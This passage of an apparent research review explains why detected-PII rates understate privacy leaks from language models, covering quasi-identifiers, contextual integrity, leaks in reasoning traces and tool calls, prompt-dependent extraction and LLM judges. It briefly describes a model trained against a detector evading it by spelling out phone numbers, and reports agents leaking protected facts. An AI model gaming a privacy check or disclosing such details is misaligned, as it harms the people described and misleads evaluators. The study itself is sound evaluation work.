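The rate becomes less reliable once developers use it as a target. For example, a developer might delete every text that a detector marks and then report that detector's rate for the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts contain PII, and the detector marks 40 of those 50 and no others. After the developer deletes those 40, the reported rate is zero, but 10 of the remaining 960 texts, or about 1%, still contain PII.

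Measuring with a second detector helps if its errors differ from the first detector's. A detector that finds 80% of such texts, and whose misses are unrelated to the first detector's, would mark about 8 of the remaining 10. If both detectors miss unusual surnames, and most of the 10 texts contain one, the second might mark only one or two. Ma and Rajtmajer used different tools for filtering and measuring, but their regular expressions and StarPII both look for fixed-format items such as email addresses, so for those items the measurement is only partly independent of the filter.

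Training against a detector carries a similar risk. If a developer penalises a model for every marked item, the model can improve its score by leaving personal details out or by writing them in forms the detector misses, such as a phone number spelled out in words. The rate falls either way, so someone has to read some unmarked outputs to find out which happened.

Even choosing between system prompts by their measured rates can mislead. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, all with a true rate of 1%, and tests each on 1,000 outputs. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 0.5%. Testing that prompt again on new outputs removes this bias.

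Ma and Rajtmajer's other privacy test shows that scores are hard to interpret after filtering. They ran membership inference attacks, where a score of 50% is no better than guessing. For Reddit texts written by GPT-4o-mini, one attack scored 100% before they removed the texts that a small model predicted most easily, and 52.1% afterwards. Two other attacks scored 0% before the removal, which is as revealing as 100% because an attacker could reverse every answer.

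Ma and Rajtmajer conclude that the filter is necessary for privacy. That may be right, but the attacks and the filter both rely largely on how easily a model predicts a text. Removing the most predictable texts could therefore bring the score close to 50% without making the remaining texts equally safe against other attacks. Ma and Rajtmajer also say that small changes to the filter thresholds can affect the attack results, and that the thresholds need careful tuning for each model. A test on new posts, with thresholds fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

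### Why a low rate doesn't show that private data are safe

Ma and Rajtmajer print one original post next to its synthetic version. The original describes a family that has recently become homeless, and the synthetic text keeps the sister, the daughter with autism, the homelessness and the month of missed rent. It replaces the rent amount with a mask and changes some facts. The twins, for example, are adults in the original but seem to be children in the synthetic text. The researchers present the surviving details as a strength because these details make the text useful for studying poverty.

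The synthetic text contains no name, email address or other item from StarPII's six classes, so it should count as clean. A relative or a social worker might still recognise the family. Changing the facts gives some protection, but the detected-entity rate would be the same if they had been left unchanged.

The formal privacy guarantee doesn't settle the matter either. It covers the choice among the five condensed versions in step 3. Each version gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of

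σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 4, the weakest of the three settings with noise, σ is 1.20, which is larger than the whole range of the scores. The program's choice is then close to random. But all five versions are summaries of the same private post, and the noise doesn't limit what any of them reveals.

Ma and Rajtmajer also warn that their tests examine one text at a time. Someone who collected many synthetic texts might be able to combine rare details that recur across them into a profile of one person, even if each text seemed safe by itself.

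## What leaks does the rate miss?

A detected-entity rate near zero means that a detector marked almost nothing in the text an evaluator scanned, which came from prompts the evaluator chose. The synthetic Reddit post about a recognisable homeless family would pass this test. Better detectors will catch more unusual surnames, but they won't find a leak that contains no identifier, depends on who receives the text, occurs in unscanned text, or needs an untried prompt.

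### Disclosure without an identifier

Suppose that a model trained on a clinic's letters writes:

> The woman who runs the flower shop opposite the station has started the tablets they give people after a first seizure.

The sentence contains no name, number or address, but anyone who knows the shop still learns something private about its owner. The original letter may have given her name and the drug's name, but the model has paraphrased both, so a search for strings from the letter would find nothing either.

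Here one description is enough to identify her. Quasi-identifiers usually do it in combination. Suppose that an output describes a nurse in her early forties who has twins and lives in a city of 200,000. If half the residents are women, 7% of the women are in their early forties, 2% of those are nurses and 3% of those nurses have twins, the expected number of people who fit is

200,000 × 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 4.2

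If an output describes a nurse in terms that fit about four people, adding a detail that only one in 20 such people share, such as a recent move from abroad, reduces the expected number to about 0.2. A real person who fits the full description is then probably the only one. A detector with a class for occupations would mark "nurse" regardless of how many people fit the description. An evaluator who has the source records can count how many of them match it.

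A model can also infer personal information that neither its training data nor the prompt states. Suppose a user pastes in posts from an anonymous forum account and asks what the author is like. The posts mention a sharps bin, a blood test before every drive and a packet of sweets in the car. The model replies that the author probably has type 1 diabetes. A detector with a health class might mark "diabetes", just as it might in an encyclopedia article.

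An evaluator needs writers whose attributes are known to measure such inferences, and a baseline accuracy for comparison. If 10% of the writers have diabetes, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time but reveals nothing about which writers have it.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested a related kind of disclosure. The system prompt contained synthetic records for three people and an instruction to disclose each record only to the person it concerned. A logged-in user then asked yes-or-no questions about someone else. Both sizes of Apertus, an open Swiss model, answered 93% of the questions about diagnoses correctly. A filter that looks for identifiers would miss a leak like this because the answer "yes" doesn't contain one.

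Because a model can answer correctly by luck, Otroshi Shahreza took another set of questions, changed one field in the record so that the correct answer changed, and asked again. A model that ignores the record and always gives the same answer can't be right both times, and one that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions is right both times in 25% of pairs. Without a reasoning step, most models answered 56 to 88% of these questions but got both versions right in only 2 to 26% of pairs, which means that many of their answers disclosed little. The models did better when they reasoned first.

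A refusal can reveal personal information, though most privacy tests would count it as safe. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If half the people had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a particular person had one from 50% to 75%.

### The same sentence to a doctor and to an employer

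A detector marks the name in "Nora Whitfield has epilepsy" whether the sentence is in a message to her neurologist, where it is routine, or in one to her manager, where it is a leak.

The theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Nissenbaum developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people's actions are already in view. She argued that gathering and spreading information must suit the setting and follow its norms. Her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) lists five parameters that anyone judging a flow of information has to specify. The last, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information passes from one party to the other.

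| Parameter | Message to the neurologist | Message to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nora Whitfield, as a patient | Nora Whitfield, as an employee |
| Sender | Her clinic's assistant | Her company's assistant |
| Recipient | Her neurologist | Her manager |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Without her knowledge |

A span detector receives only the sentence, so it can recognise the subject's name and perhaps the type of information, but not the other three parameters. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives a similar pair of cases, in which a physician may receive medical data that a bank's loan officer should not.

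On Nissenbaum's account, a flow of information violates privacy only if it is inappropriate. A detected-entity rate can therefore both overcount and undercount violations. It counts the appropriate message to the neurologist, and it misses the inappropriate one to the manager if the assistant writes "she" instead of the name.

Evaluators can build the context into a test. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 936 tasks to 12 AI agents, systems that let a model use tools such as email and calendars. Each task lists the protected facts and who must not receive them. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager an update on job applicants. An agent running GPT-6 Astra mentioned that one applicant had disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager was entitled to know how far the applicant had got in the hiring process, but not to see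 the background check. The applicants' names belonged in the email, so a detector would have marked the email with or without the leak.

The agents were worst at protecting the kinds of information that detectors seldom look for. These are averages over all 12 agents:

| Protected information | Share leaked |
|---|---|
| Credit card information | 17.1% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
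| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Some of the norms are also open to dispute. A human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of 157 sampled protected labels, but thought hotel staff could properly receive some of a guest's preferences.

Inferred facts are harder to judge. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for a piece of data also cover what someone can infer from it. A forum's members may accept strangers reading their posts but not a stranger's software inferring their illnesses. An evaluator who wants to count such inferences as leaks has to decide on a norm for the inference itself.

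### Reasoning traces and tool calls

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Suppose the trace contains "Her mobile is 214-555-0134, but I must not give it out" and the answer is "I can't share that number." A scan of only the answer would miss the number. Whether the number has leaked depends on who can read the trace. Some products display the trace, and others store it in logs.

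*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models more room to reason made their final answers more cautious but put more private data into their reasoning traces. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, March 2026) measured how much more personal information six models repeat when they reason step by step. The researchers put a synthetic detail, such as an email address or a card number, into the conversation and then asked for it, either directly or with a request to explain each step before giving a final answer. They ran 100 tests for each of 11 types of information and counted a leak if the detail reappeared in the steps or the answer.

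| Model | Direct request | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Mixtral | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Average | 52.3% | 86.3% |

The increase was largest for some of the most sensitive details. Llama 3.3 repeated Social Security numbers in 4% of direct tests and all step-by-step tests. Another experiment limited the length of the reasoning. Most models' leakage jumped as soon as they could reason at all and then levelled off, but o3's kept rising with the limit, from almost zero to 53%.

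The 86.3% includes details that appeared only in the final answer, so it is not a rate for traces alone. The two requests also differ in wording, which may explain part of the 34-point increase. In the test conversations, the person who asked for the detail had supplied it as their own. Ahrend and colleagues assume the assistant should follow a rule against restating personal information. Repeating the detail breaks that rule but tells the person nothing new, though it would matter if someone else could read the trace.

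Otroshi Shahreza's test comes closer to measuring a leak in that sense, because the records belonged to other people. It also counts leaks in reasoning traces separately. In the four model families that could reason before answering, between 3 and 49% of complete replies disclosed protected information only in the trace. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3 8B's final answers that contained a leak fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies contained one in either the answer or the trace. An evaluator who scanned only the answers would have reported an improvement. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

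Tool calls are easy to overlook for the same reason. The agent that disclosed the misdemeanour did so in an email. A detector would find no personal information in a closing message to the coordinator such as "I've sent the update". An agent that searches the web for "Nora Whitfield epilepsy driving licence" has given her diagnosis to a search company before it writes anything to the user. An evaluator has to record the content and destination of every call to catch such cases.

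### Prompts that nobody tried

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 10,000 ordinary questions about deliveries, and the detector marks nothing in its answers. The next user asks for a summary of recent complaints, and the chatbot writes, "Nora Whitfield of 12 Mill Lane says her parcel arrived open."

Even if the 10,000 questions were a random sample of real traffic, the 95% confidence interval would extend up to 0.04%, or about 380 replies per million. That upper limit applies only to questions like those in the sample, and someone who wants personal information will choose different ones.

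Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, show how much the form of a request can affect leakage. They inserted synthetic personal details into the legal and medical texts from SPY, the test set described earlier, and tested 24 models with six kinds of request. They counted a leak if any of the targeted details appeared word for word in the response. GPT-5-mini, which they list as GPT-5, leaked in 0.0% of tests when the request resembled a database query and in 93.4% when it asked for a rewritten version of the text. Because the test counted only exact copies, the 93.4% isn't evidence of leaks by paraphrase.

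An average over the six kinds of request hides this risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini have almost the same overall leak rates, 46.1% and 47.5%, but different weaknesses.

| Kind of request | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 56.1% | 93.4% |
| Summary | 54.3% | 86.6% |
| Indirect question | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| Database query | 7.6% | 0.0% |

A company whose product mainly summarises documents would get a poor estimate of its own risk from either average.

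The same is true of information from training data. Nakka and colleagues found that more capable attackers with a limited number of queries can raise extraction rates up to fivefold. They fine-tuned GPT-J-6B, now an old model, on the Enron emails. With 256 queries per person, they then extracted the correct address for 58 to 73% of people, depending on the method. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared anywhere among the model's guesses, so an attacker would still have to work out which guess was right.

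The number of leaks an evaluator verifies under ordinary prompts is a lower bound on the number someone could extract from the model. The detected-entity rate doesn't provide such a bound unless the detections are verified, because most of the detected values may be invented.

Repeating the same task can also reveal more leaks. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks that leaked at least once was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run. For Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework, it rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. If every task had the same independent 32.5% chance of leaking in each run, 86% would have leaked at least once. Some tasks evidently leak nearly every time and others hardly ever, so testing a wider range of tasks would probably reveal more leaks than repeating the same ones.

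### Using a language model as the judge

An evaluator can ask another language model whether an output discloses something it shouldn't. That model can account for paraphrases and, if the evaluator describes the context, for who receives the information.

Deniz and colleagues rescored their privacy test with a judge, gpt-oss-120b, and compared its ranking of the 24 models with the ranking from exact string matching. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

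τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result of 0.862 means that the two methods agreed on the order of about 257 of the 276 pairs of models. This is good evidence that a narrow measure can still order models when the evaluator knows the true values. It is weaker evidence for a detected-entity rate, which has no list of true values to search for. Both methods also looked for the same inserted details, so their agreement is little evidence about leaks that involve none of those details.

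Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes reformatted a detail, for instance by adding dashes to a phone number. The judge caught these leaks, but exact string matching missed them. The model dropped from first place to sixth when the judge scored the responses. Several Qwen 3.5 models repeated details in a visible reasoning trace and then replaced them with placeholders in the answer. String matching counted those responses as leaks, but the judge usually did not. If users can see the trace, string matching gave the better result.

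Judges also make mistakes, both false alarms and missed leaks. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge looked for sensitive diagnoses in generated text. A human annotator checked 300 of its verdicts and found no missed diagnoses, but 19 of the 51 positive verdicts were wrong. In 15 of those 19, the judge had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The leakage judge in *PersistBench* (2026) had 68% precision and 85% recall on 52 samples, which implies that 8 of its 25 flags were wrong and that it missed 3 of 20 real cases. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026) was too lenient. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, and in 38 of the 43 disagreements it had overlooked information that the model used.

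Judges seem to be most reliable when they are told exactly what to look for. Guo and colleagues gave theirs a list of protected facts and forbidden recipients, and it agreed with a human on 92% of 50 tasks. Judging what a reader could infer is much harder, and it is also where evaluators most need a judge. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) reports both kinds of test using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A judge that decided whether an action had leaked a given item scored about 0.51. Another, which decided what someone could infer from a text, scored about a sixth of that, little better than chance.

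A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's outputs it reads. Ahrend and colleagues scored judges and detectors with a version of F1 that gives card and Social Security numbers nine times the weight of names. A judge built on Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on outputs from Llama and Mixtral, but only 0.256 on those from DeepSeek-R1. GLiNER2, a much smaller entity detector, never scored below 0.619. An evaluator who uses a judge to compare models therefore needs human labels for each model's outputs, as with a detector, and can use the same correction methods.

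A judge run by another company receives any personal details the evaluator sends it, as a public search engine would. A test on real records therefore needs a judge that runs on the evaluator's own machines.
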